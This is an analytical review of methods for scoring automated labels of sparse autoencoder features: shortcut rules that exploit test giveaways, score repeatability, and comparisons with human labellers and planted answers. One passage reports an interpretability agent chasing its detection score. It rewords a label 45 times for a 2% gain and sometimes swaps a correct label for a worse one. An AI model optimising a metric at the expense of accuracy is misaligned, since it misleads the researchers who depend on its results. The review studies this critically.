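Neuronpedia stores the passages, activations and scorer's answers behind this result, but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. The marks on firing passages follow from the stored activations, but their positions on silent passages are uncertain. Silent passages had 3.6 marks on average, so if the positions had been random, about 3.6/17, or 21%, of these passages would have had a mark on the ninth token, and the rule would have wrongly accepted them. Chen calculates that the rule's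 balanced accuracy would then be 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would have beaten the scorer on only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance.

The number of marks can also give away the answer, regardless of where they fall. In each silent passage, the pipeline marks as many tokens as fire at all in the average firing passage, rounded up. In firing passages, it marks only the tokens that fire more strongly, so these passages have fewer marks, 1.9 on average. A rule that answers yes unless a passage has the number of marks used for silent passages scored 0.969.

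Chen also gives a formula for the most that any such rule can score. If P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of marks on firing and silent passages, then

best balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV(P₊, P₋))

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose that 60% of firing passages have one mark and 40% have two, while half of the silent passages have two and half have four. The distance is 0.6, so the best rule scores 0.8. It answers yes to passages with one mark, which accepts 60% of the firing passages and rejects all of the silent ones. If the tester copied the marks for each silent passage from a randomly chosen firing passage of the same length, the distance would be 0 and no rule of this kind could beat guessing. Chen proposes this fix but hasn't built or scored such a test.

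The giveaway differs in other tests. Neuronpedia's newer tests for Gemma 2 use longer passages in which the strongest token can be anywhere, so nothing like the ninth-token trick works (the centre rule scores 0.552). Counting marks still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the stored scorers, though on only 12 features. EleutherAI's delphi library no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks one particular position in silent passages, and answering no whenever that position is marked scores 0.978. Chen also noticed that, for every feature, delphi had shown the explainer 10 of the 50 firing passages it later used for testing. SAEBench's detection test shows passages without marks, so these rules can't be used there.

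### Five passages at the top of the list

OpenAI's simulation test has no marks, but it mixes two very different kinds of passage, those where the feature fires most strongly and random ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a later protocol with the same design, which scores features on five strongly firing fragments and five random ones.

OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen ignored the labels and predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the rest. This rule scored an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which was given the labels and predicted each token separately. The rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen devised it after seeing the data, so its score may be somewhat inflated. A predictor given the true average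 activation of every passage, but no information about individual tokens, would have scored 0.288.

GPT-4 never saw the order of the list, so it can't have used this rule. A scorer may also infer from the label which passages are the strong ones, and it should get credit for that. But the comparison shows that a score of 0.16 or even 0.28 on this test isn't evidence that a label picks out the right words. It also complicates comparisons between scorers. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197 on the same neurons with the same labels, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that gap came from telling passages apart, and only 0.010 from telling tokens apart within a passage.

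### Did the scorers use the giveaways?

A giveaway in the data does no harm if the scorers ignore it. Chen tested whether they did most directly on the few fuzzing passages where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. Each of three scorers judged 11 firing passages with no mark on the ninth token and five silent passages with one. They accepted nine, nine and ten of the 11, about as often as they accepted other firing passages, and rejected all five silent ones. So there was no sign that they followed the rule, although 16 passages per scorer is very few. It is less clear whether they counted marks. They did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did better (rank correlations of about 0.3), which could mean that they used the number of marks or that some features are easier by any method.

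The giveaway matters more if it changes which features look well labelled, and Chen wrote down a test of this before running it. For 49 features, Jev produced simulation scores both on Neuronpedia's centred snippets and on passages of ordinary text without the giveaway. Chen also calculated what each feature would score if the scorer simply predicted firing on the centre token. If centring were the main influence on the ranking, the snippet scores should resemble the centre-token scores more than they resemble the ordinary-text scores.

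The snippet scores matched the scores on ordinary text more closely than the centre-token scores, with rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.51. By the criterion set in advance, the test therefore did not show that the giveaway reorders features. It doesn't establish the reverse either, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations, −0.52 to 0.06, includes zero. To see how sensitive the test was, Chen ran it on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences. It detected harm only once centring had a weight of 0.6, so it would probably have missed a smaller distortion.

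Jev averaged 0.478 on the snippets and 0.331 on ordinary text, and scored lower on ordinary text for 44 of the 49 features. Centring may not be the only reason, because the ordinary passages were also longer and a larger share of them were random. A reader comparing a score from one site with a score from another paper could easily mistake a difference of this size for a difference between labels.

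Scorers trained on such data are more likely to earn a score without using the label. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's snippets to predict which tokens a feature fires on, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much, though some of this may come from words in the snippets that tend to make features fire. On ordinary text, the model trained with labels scored only 0.193.

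### The real label against a shuffled one

Chen's results on ordinary text are the best evidence in the audit that scoring can work. For each of the 49 features, Chen cut ten 64-token passages from a web corpus. Five contained a firing at a random position, and the other five were chosen at random. Chen got the activations by rerunning GPT-2 Small, and they depended heavily on a special start marker that had begun the SAE's training text. On Neuronpedia's snippets, the new activations had a median correlation with the stored ones of 0.98 when Chen included the marker and 0.08 when Chen left it out.

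Chen then scored each feature twice, once with its own label and once with a label belonging to another feature. These are the average correlations, along with those of some predictors that used no label:

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Jev, real label | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real label | 0.194 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen with the answers | 0.171 |
| True average of each passage | 0.166 |
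| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled label | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features, chosen with the answers | 0.015 |
| Jev, shuffled label | 0.013 |

Both scorers did hardly better than nothing with the wrong label, so nearly all of their success depended on having the right one. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of the 0.331) came from choosing the right tokens within a passage. Llama's result was weaker. It beat its own shuffled control on 41 of the 49 features, but against a predictor given the best position for each feature, it won on 25 and lost on 24. These results come from one SAE on a small, old model, and Chen did not run a current frontier model as a scorer.

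Chen derives a reporting standard from these comparisons. Researchers should report each score beside that of the best explanation-free rule on the same items, chosen from a list fixed in advance. The score counts as evidence about the label only if it beats that rule's score and if substituting a shuffled label lowers it to the rule's score or below.

The shuffled label, one half of the standard, shows whether the scorer's answers depend on the label. On OpenAI's neurons, shuffling the labels cut Jev's score from 0.197 to 0.017, so Jev was clearly using them, even though an explanation-free rule scored higher, at 0.227. The other half of the standard, the explanation-free rule, shows how easy the test is without any knowledge of the feature. If a tester passed every label that scored above 0.8 on Neuronpedia's fuzzing items, a scorer that had picked up the ninth-token rule would pass practically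 every label, and the chance that an unreliable source passes a label (the a of the Bayesian model) would be close to 1.

Failing the standard is not evidence against a label. On Neuronpedia's items, a perfect label used by a perfect scorer could beat the ninth-token rule by at most 0.021, so a scorer that relies on the label and makes ordinary mistakes will score below the rule. In that case the problem is with the test, and the sensible response is to build better items.

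Passing the standard doesn't establish much about a label either. A shuffled label usually concerns a completely different subject, so nearly any label that is roughly on topic will beat it. For example, the label "stop" would easily beat a shuffled label for the GPT-2 XL neuron that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label borrowed from a feature that fires on similar text would be much harder to beat, and would help test whether the original label singles out its own feature. Neither control tests whether the feature itself is meaningful, which comparisons with random-weight networks are meant to do.

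### Scoring the same feature again

Chen also asked whether the scores could be used to choose between different labels for one feature. The 49 features had 105 labels on Neuronpedia, usually two each. For 36 of the features, the label that scored best on the centred snippets also scored best on ordinary text. The best label differed for the other 13, but when Chen split a single set of passages in half, it differed between the halves roughly as often, so the 13 differences are little evidence that the giveaway had misled the scorer. With so few passages per feature, the scorer couldn't reliably identify the better of two labels under any conditions.

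Van der Ben and colleagues had studied this kind of inconsistency on a larger scale in July 2026. They used SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland, and computed four scores for each feature: simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity measure from FADE. Then they changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus that supplied the passages (a general web mixture called the Pile, a cleaned web corpus called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
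- the random draw of ten firing passages from the feature's strongest 100, which they made five times
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label, using three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each change, first for Pythia and then for Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues regard an ICC below 0.5 as poor and one above 0.75 as good.

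| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection scores are almost as stable under a new explainer as under new wording, but none of the four scores is stable when the passages change. Some of the variation between corpora may be legitimate, since a feature for legal terms will behave differently on Wikipedia and on code. But that doesn't explain the inconsistent results between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, and it can't explain variation between new draws from the same corpus.

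In the simulation row for draws, the ICC is slightly negative, although a share of variation can't be negative. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, interpret a negative value as an unlucky estimate of something close to zero. They also warn that one version of the formula, which van der Ben and colleagues used for draws, assumes that all runs have the same average apart from chance. If the averages differ, the formula counts that difference as inconsistency between features and gives a misleadingly low result.

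The average simulation scores differed greatly across the five draws. They were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus, so the draws rank in the same order for both models. Independent random draws for well over 100 features should give nearly equal averages, so something probably affected all features in a draw at once, perhaps a shared random seed. Removing these shifts, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC to roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, which are both still very poor.

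Another reason for caution about the simulation result is that the prompt printed in the paper has the scorer give one number per text, although the paper defines the score as a correlation over tokens. If the scorer worked this way, each score is a correlation over perhaps 10 or 20 texts. Chance alone would give such correlations a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.33, and the observed scatter within a draw was 0.21 to 0.35. A token-by-token simulation test might be much more consistent. The detection result doesn't have this problem.

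### Stable averages, unstable rankings

Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, but the ICC was 0.18, so the test was less dependable than someone would conclude from the averages alone.

Psychologists know this pattern from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. Almost everyone is slower when the word is the name of another colour. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that experimenters call such an effect reliable if it turns up every time, while researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable if it ranks people in the same order every time. When people are alike, the effect is easier to reproduce, but the people are harder to rank consistently because noise hides the small differences between them.

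For the same amount of noise, the ICC is lower when the features' true scores vary less. Suppose noise gives each score a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05, it is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2.

Pythia's detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.055 within a draw. The test used ten firing passages and ten silent ones with yes-or-no answers, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. A typical feature and a fairly good one therefore differ by about one answer. The noise averages out over 239 such scores, so the mean is steady, but each feature's rank depends largely on luck.

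People often use these scores to find a few well-labelled features at the top of the ranking, either to study or to steer a model with. The top tens by simulation score hardly overlapped from one draw to the next. Shifts in the average can't explain this, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

The top-ranked features can change even when the ICC is good. Pythia's detection scores had an ICC of 0.75 across explainers, but the overlap that van der Ben and colleagues report amounts to one shared feature in the top ten. For Apertus, with an ICC of 0.85, it amounts to three. Ties probably explain part of this, since scores that move in steps of 0.05 leave many features tied.

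### How much can one score show?

When the ICC is low, a single score is weak evidence about a single feature. Suppose a label scores 0.70 for detection when the average is 0.62. With an ICC of 0.18, the best guess for its score on another draw is 0.62 + 0.18 × 0.08, or about 0.63. Most of its apparent advantage was luck, and a reader who chose the feature for its high score should expect a lower one on another draw.

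The source of the luck is less clear. Each new draw changed the explainer's examples as well as the test passages, so a different label could also have changed the score. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that the labels stayed much the same and that the scores varied because the test passages did. Their best example is a Pythia feature whose five labels all described algebraic equations, three of them in the same words. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

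That example is convincing, but the general measure of similarity between labels is less convincing. It averaged about 0.89 across draws, on a scale where 1 means identical. But one Apertus feature got labels about headings, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly language from the four corpora, and those unrelated labels still scored 0.81. Labels that average 0.89 could therefore differ substantially in meaning. Another Apertus feature was labelled "biographical information" in one draw and "specific names, places, or technical terms" in another. So some of the inconsistency probably comes from the explainer. Testing how far to trust one fixed label would require an experiment that keeps the label and changes only the test passages.

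Low repeatability may partly explain two earlier findings about scores. Huang and colleagues found that simulation scores didn't predict how accurate OpenAI's best labels were, and Puri and colleagues found little benefit from choosing labels with high scores. When one of two correlated quantities is measured with noise, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the noisy measure's ICC. With an ICC of 0.2, even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.45. Knowing this doesn't help a reader in practice, because the noisy score is the only one they have.

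Averages over many features are much safer because the noise cancels out, but they still need careful handling when researchers compare one kind of SAE with another. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much five sources contributed to the variation in scores: the design of the SAE, the corpus, the draw, the explainer and the wording. The design of the SAE accounted for 3% or less in seven of the eight combinations of score and model, and 15% in the other. The other four sources made up the rest. The team concludes that published differences between SAEs may be differences between scoring procedures.

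These results do not show that the designs are equally good, because they give differences between designs relative to the spread of individual scores, and noise widens that spread. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* makes the same point about groups of people: poor reliability makes the differences between them look smaller than they are. The largest difference between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation scores on Pythia, and a more repeatable test might have found a larger one.

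Van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring features on several draws and reporting the ICC or the overlap between the top features. They suggest treating an ICC below 0.5, or an overlap less than twice chance, as a warning. Researchers should also state the corpus, how they chose the examples, the number of draws and the explainer.

Averaging the draws would help too. If the errors in different draws are independent, the average of k draws has an ICC of

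k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Starting from 0.18, a detection score would need 14 draws to reach 0.75, and starting from 0.07, the figure for Apertus, it would need 40. Detection takes little enough compute to make this realistic for a handful of important features, but not for the millions in a public directory.

More draws reduce random error but not an error built into the test. On Neuronpedia's centred snippets, the ninth-token rule would still score about 0.98 however many times someone repeated the test.

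## Comparing the explainer with people and with known answers

A score is one language model's assessment of a label that another model wrote, and repeating the test does not change that. To find out how far to trust an explainer, researchers need evidence from another source. They have used people, who can rate labels or write their own, and artificial features whose meaning someone fixed in advance.

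### People as raters

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels on 700 passages, with at least five passages per label. The raters chose one of four options, the lowest for a label unrelated to the text and the highest for one that describes which tokens the feature fires on. A label's average rating had a rank correlation of 0.69 with its fuzzing score, 0.60 with its simulation score and 0.59 with its detection score. The correlations were much lower for two other scores. Surprisal, which checks whether a label makes passages where the feature fires easier for a language model to predict, reached 0.34. Embedding, which turns labels and passages into vectors and checks whether passages where the feature fires lie closer to the label than other passages do, reached 0.32.

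With 81 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.55 to 0.79, so these figures don't show that fuzzing tracks human opinion better than simulation or detection does. All three clearly track it to some extent.

Human ratings may have the same gap as the scores. The four options make sense only for passages on which the feature fires, so the raters probably saw few or no passages that fitted the label but on which the feature did not fire. A rater would have given high marks to the label "stop" for the neuron that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop". The agreement between raters and scores is good evidence that the labels describe the passages on which features fire, but much weaker evidence that they predict firing on new text.

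An earlier study shows how generous raters can be. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) tried five prompts for labelling the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Five members of the team then rated the labels from 1 to 5. They could see each neuron's activations but not which prompt had produced each label. GPT-4's labels averaged between 4.3 and 4.4 for every prompt. On neurons from the same pool, GPT-4's labels had average simulation scores of only about 0.22. The scorer was GPT-3.5, a weaker model than OpenAI had used, which probably explains part of the gap. But people who see a label beside the activations may also judge that it fits activations they couldn't have predicted from it.

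When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, their ratings depended a good deal on the prompt. Labels written from OpenAI's original format, which lists every token with its activation, got an average rating of 3.5. Those written from plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens got 4.3. So the weak explainer's poor record was partly due to how the researchers presented the evidence.

### People as explainers

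OpenAI found in 2023 that people wrote better labels than GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison with SAE features, for which people labelled 100 features. These are the median scores:

| Labels by | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
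| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The two larger models do as well as people on fuzzing and detection, but people are still ahead on simulation, which was OpenAI's main test in 2023. Explainers may therefore have caught up on the first two tests partly because those tests are easier and partly because the models were explaining SAE features instead of neurons.

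The level scores could also mean that fuzzing and detection can't distinguish a good label from an excellent one. Moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion Llama model raised fuzzing by 0.06, and neither Claude nor people raised it further. This pattern would appear if the labels were already as good as labels can be, but also if the scorer couldn't make use of anything better. (According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI's scorers also improved with size without matching people.)

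### Fifty labels checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne made the fullest recent comparison in autumn 2025, as part of the SPAR research programme. They took the first 50 features of a 16,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B and labelled them with EleutherAI's delphi library, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as both explainer and scorer. They then wrote their own labels and checked delphi's against five requirements. A label had to cover most of the feature's firings, take no more than two short sentences, remain accurate for edge cases and weak firings, have a clear boundary, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

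Nineteen of the 50 labels, or 38%, failed at least one requirement:

| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | |
| An output feature described by its input | 7 | A feature that anticipates words to do with applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing weekdays and time ranges, where 14 would do |

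For a reader who wants to know when a feature fires, the error rate may be 18% rather than 38%. The three unclear labels were technically correct, and the seven for output features may describe the input well enough, which leaves nine that misdescribed the firing. A reader who wants to use a label to steer the model would count the seven output-feature labels as serious failures. The sample is also small, so even if all the judgments were right, the 95% interval around 38% runs from about 26% to 52%. The same people set the requirements, wrote the alternatives and did the marking.

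### People, an agent and delphi

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to avoid these failures. OpenAI had already found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the activations. The new agent, also based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could do this repeatedly. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, write sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature, change one element of a sentence at a time, and turn the feature up or down while Gemma generated text. In one case it tested the hypothesis that a feature responded to the word "video" by writing sentences about music videos. These didn't activate the feature, which was about recorded evidence. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

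Human interpretability researchers labelled features too, using Neuronpedia's tools for testing prompts and steering. For 27 features, all three sets of labels went through the same scoring:

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| People | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

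The experts' labels scored lowest by a wide margin, though the experts had investigated the features most carefully. There are at least three possible explanations: the scorer may have misapplied careful labels, the features may have had no short description, or the experts' labels may have been worse.

One feature strongly supports the idea that the scorer was at fault. Delphi's label for it, "The phrase 'so far'", got 97.5% for detection. The human label, that it fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", got 59%. But anyone who applied the human label correctly would accept every passage containing "so far", just as with delphi's label. They could lose points only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" where the feature doesn't fire, and those phrases are rare in random text. So the extra detail can't account for a drop of nearly 40 points unless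 the scorer misread it.

The scorer's individual answers would show how it reached 59%. If the test had equal numbers of firing and silent passages, that score could mean that the scorer accepted all the firing passages and 82% of the silent ones, perhaps because it applied the label to every "to". It could also mean that the scorer rejected all the silent passages and accepted only 18% of the firing ones, perhaps because it required all the listed phrases at once.

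Another human label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% for detection and 26.5% for fuzzing, although the researchers found it accurate in manual tests. Both scores are well below chance, so the scorer must have picked the wrong passages fairly consistently. This suggests that the scorer misinterpreted the label, but the label could also have been wrong.

Parkhamchuk and Payne favour the view that the features are the limiting factor, though they call their results weak evidence for it. They argue that a feature's strongest firings often look tidy, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier, so an accurate label needs qualifications that are hard for a scorer to apply. To support this, they grouped features by the share of activation that falls on a feature's single most common token. The best score from any of the three methods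 averaged 91.6% for features where that share was at least half, and 76.7% for features where it was under a tenth.

Each of those groups has only five features, and the best of three attempts isn't a ceiling, since a fourth method might do better. A ceiling also can't explain why the experts did worse than delphi, because both labelled the same features. Even in the group with the highest share, where a short description plainly exists, people scored 70.0% and delphi 89.5%. The features may still explain why the agent's extra work didn't improve its results.

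The remaining possibility is that the experts wrote worse labels. Their embedding scores, which are almost level with those of the other labels, offer a small clue. An embedding score depends mostly on whether a label and a passage share a subject, and conditions such as "as part of" have little effect on it. So the experts' labels probably had the right subject, and their low detection and fuzzing scores came from how the experts set the limits of each label or how the scorer interpreted those limits. The near-parity in Paulo and colleagues' comparison also shows that people can write labels that score well. The experts in the later study were trying to meet five requirements, several of which the scoring test doesn't reward.

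A better experiment could separate the three readings by having people apply both delphi's and the experts' labels to the same passages without knowing where the labels came from. If the scorer was the problem, the experts' labels should match delphi's, and should gain more than delphi's from a scorer stronger than Haiku 4.5. If the experts' labels were worse, they would still score lower. If the features have no short description, both sets would remain mediocre, and only much longer labels would help. The silent passages should also include near misses, because the experts worked carefully on boundaries that random passages hardly test.

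### When the reference label is wrong

Comparing an explainer's labels with existing ones takes less work than asking people, but the result depends on the existing labels and on the model used to judge the match. One study has estimated how much each contributes to apparent failures.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write labels for its own SAE features from their directions alone, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. GPT-4.1 mini then compared the new labels with Neuronpedia's for 1,550 features that the explainer hadn't seen, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. The researchers took 100 of the labels that got 0 and examined them by hand:

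| Source of the apparent failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's label was wrong or ambiguous | 43.5% |
| The judge missed a match | 11% |
| The feature fires too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The explainer was wrong | 27% |

In one case, a feature fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label described it as technical terms for computational processes. The trained explainer correctly wrote that the feature marks comparisons or contrasts, but its explanation was scored 0.

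Li and colleagues also count the rare features as explainer errors, so the explainer was at fault in about 45% of these cases and the reference labels in 43.5%. The sample contains only complete disagreements, which bad reference labels cause more often than good ones do. It also leaves out every case in which the explainer had learned a mistake from Neuronpedia and scored well for repeating it. The sample therefore can't show whether the share of bad labels across Neuronpedia is higher or lower than 43.5%.

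The judge's own record is mixed. The paper reports 81.25% agreement between the judge and a human annotator, but that figure gives partial credit for near agreement. When asked which of two labels better matched the reference, the annotator and the judge gave the same answer in 64 of 100 cases and opposite answers in three. In most of the rest, one picked a label and the other called it a tie.

An explainer trained on Neuronpedia's labels can apparently write better ones. In a simulation test, the new labels averaged 0.45 and Neuronpedia's averaged 0.43. The gap is small, but it shows that agreement with Neuronpedia would have been a poor measure of progress, because an explainer would score lower each time it corrected one of Neuronpedia's errors.

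The errors probably don't come from anything specific to Neuronpedia. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports an experiment in which an explainer wrote new labels for 360 features from each of several models, using the five passages that activated each feature most. The new labels scored about as well as Neuronpedia's.

### Planted answers

If someone builds a feature to respond to a particular thing, the correct label is known, so a wrong label must be the explainer's error. In 2023 OpenAI made a small set of such tests, called neuron puzzles, which are artificial patterns of activations designed to fit known descriptions. Lee and colleagues gave 19 of them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and used an embedding model to measure how similar each label was to the correct one. GPT-3.5 averaged between 0.84 and 0.85, and GPT-4 between 0.86 and 0.87.

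Those high numbers are misleading, because even on randomly chosen real neurons, many of which had no good label, GPT-3.5's labels had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.85 with OpenAI's. So it isn't clear how many of the 19 puzzles either model solved. The differences between prompts were of only borderline statistical significance.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger test, with more than 2,000 artificial functions. Many involve arithmetic or rearranging strings. The ones closest to SAE features take a word and return a number for how strongly it relates to a hidden subject, such as plants and botany. A language model, Vicuna-13B, computes the number and follows its instructions fairly well. Words that people had listed for a subject averaged 0.85, and words listed for other subjects averaged 0.08. Sixty functions respond to either of two subjects, to imitate polysemantic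 neurons. Others have a built-in exception, such as a function that gives the capital of every country except those in South America.

The explainer can run each function on any input. The best explainer was an agent that chose its own inputs and revised its hypothesis based on the results, but it still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to get the overall behaviour right but miss local details.

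The marking was lenient in the same way as a detection test with random silent passages. To mark a description written in words, a language model picked which of three input–output pairs matched it. One pair came from the function and two from other functions of the same type, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Suppose an explainer overlooks the South American exception and writes "gives the capital of a country". If the true pair is Germany–Berlin and the others are Germany–Europe and ruby–red, the description passes. Only a test pair from South America would reveal the mistake.

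The 48% figure is for agents built on 2023 models, and today's explainers would very likely do better. It is hard to say how much better, because more recent work has tended to use published findings instead of planted answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to reproduce the conclusions of six studies in which people had worked out what parts of a model do and how they group together. Using real components makes the test more realistic, but the studies date from 2022 to 2024, so a recent model may have been trained on them and could repeat an answer without working it out. The human conclusions may also be incomplete, and then a better answer would count as a failure, as it did for the feature that marks contrasts. An artificial feature created for the test avoids both problems, though it is probably simpler than anything in a real SAE.

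### What explainers tend to get wrong

Some of the errors in these studies are systematic, so a reader who knows about them can allow for them when reading a label.

Explainers are poor at spotting spelling patterns. Language models take in text as tokens, not letters, so it is less apparent to them than to a person that several tokens end in "u". Huang and colleagues found that labels about spelling or word form were more precise than the rest, but that finding covers labels that name such a pattern, and the label "short substrings" doesn't. An explainer may well be right when it mentions spelling, even if it overlooks spelling patterns in other cases.

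Explainers also tend to describe a feature with a familiar human concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features whose automatic labels didn't match their behaviour, either when they fired or when researchers used them for steering. The paper argues that people find SAE features appealing partly because they assume the features correspond to human concepts, and that the features in well-known demonstrations may not be typical. "Coffee" and "coffins" share their first four letters but have unrelated meanings, so the title's example may combine this tendency with the weakness on spelling. OpenAI raised the possibility in 2023 that a neuron might represent a concept for which people have no word. An explainer would still have to write something, presumably the nearest familiar idea.

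Labels also drift towards whatever the scoring test rewards. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had tools for finding out what a feature does to the output but rarely used them, because the results didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments, then spent 45 attempts rewording its label to try to gain a 2% improvement, without investigating further. In several runs it found the correct label halfway through and replaced it with a worse one. As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its labels came to resemble delphi's. A simple script beat both delphi and the agent by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the highest-scoring result.

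Forty-five attempts can produce a 2% improvement by luck. Suppose all the wordings are equally good, and rewording a label shifts its score at random with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 45 independent attempts would then, on average, score about 2.2 points above the mean. Testing on new passages would remove any part of this gain that depended on the old passages, but it wouldn't correct a bias toward broad labels.

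### Swapping the explainer and the scorer

Many pipelines, including OpenAI's and EleutherAI's, use the same model to write labels and to score them. A model might understand its own phrasing better than another model would, and so score its labels too highly. Paulo and colleagues found no sign of a large effect like this. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama scored the same labels, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with both, and the median detection score was 0.72 with Claude and 0.74 with Llama.

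Similar medians can hide large differences for particular groups of features, as a study with two explainers shows. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied a problem with SAE training. In many models, a few extremely large values make most of the variation in activations lie along one direction, and an SAE uses dozens of features to reconstruct it. Those features then look like the most important ones, because removing any of them does a lot of damage. Delisle and Tan trained corrected SAEs with that direction removed and asked whether the most important features became easier to label.

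Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B wrote labels and Mistral Small 24B scored them, and then the two models exchanged roles. These are the average AUCs for GPT-2, where 0.5 is chance:

| Features | Qwen explains, Mistral scores | Mistral explains, Qwen scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most important, standard SAE | 0.470 | 0.665 |
| 100 most important, corrected SAE | 0.727 | 0.715 |
| 100 random, standard SAE | 0.753 | 0.714 |

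A reader who saw only the 0.470 would conclude that the most important features of the standard SAE have no usable labels, while one who saw only the 0.665 would conclude that the labels are mediocre but informative. No fixed correction would reconcile the two pairings, because the difference between them changes direction. When Qwen explained, scores on random features from standard SAEs were higher in all eight models tested, by 0.02 to 0.06, but scores on the most important features were lower in five of the eight, by 0.06 to 0.20.

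The conclusion about SAEs mostly holds after the exchange. With random silent passages, the correction changed the average score for the most important features in the same direction under both pairings in all eight models, but the size of the change varied. On GPT-2, the gain was 0.257 when Qwen wrote the explanations and 0.049 when Mistral did. The conclusion holds less well when the silent passages are near misses, taken from text that activates a similar feature. GPT-2's gain was then 0.22 under one pairing and slightly below zero under the other, and Qwen 2.5 7B's gain of 0.12 under one pairing also disappeared under the other.

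The experiment changed the explainer and the scorer at the same time, so it can't show whether Qwen wrote worse labels for these features or Mistral was worse at using them. Separating the two would require testing all four combinations of explainer and scorer, including the two in which a model scores its own labels.

A related problem is that an agent testing its own labels can only check the cases it generates. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that by default writes 24 test texts for each label, including edge cases and attempts to break it, and has a target accuracy of 80%. Real SAE activations determine the correct answers, so the model can't grade its own label. But by default the same model writes both the label and the test texts. The neuron labelled "days of the week" would have passed such a test unless one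 of the texts had included "on Google".

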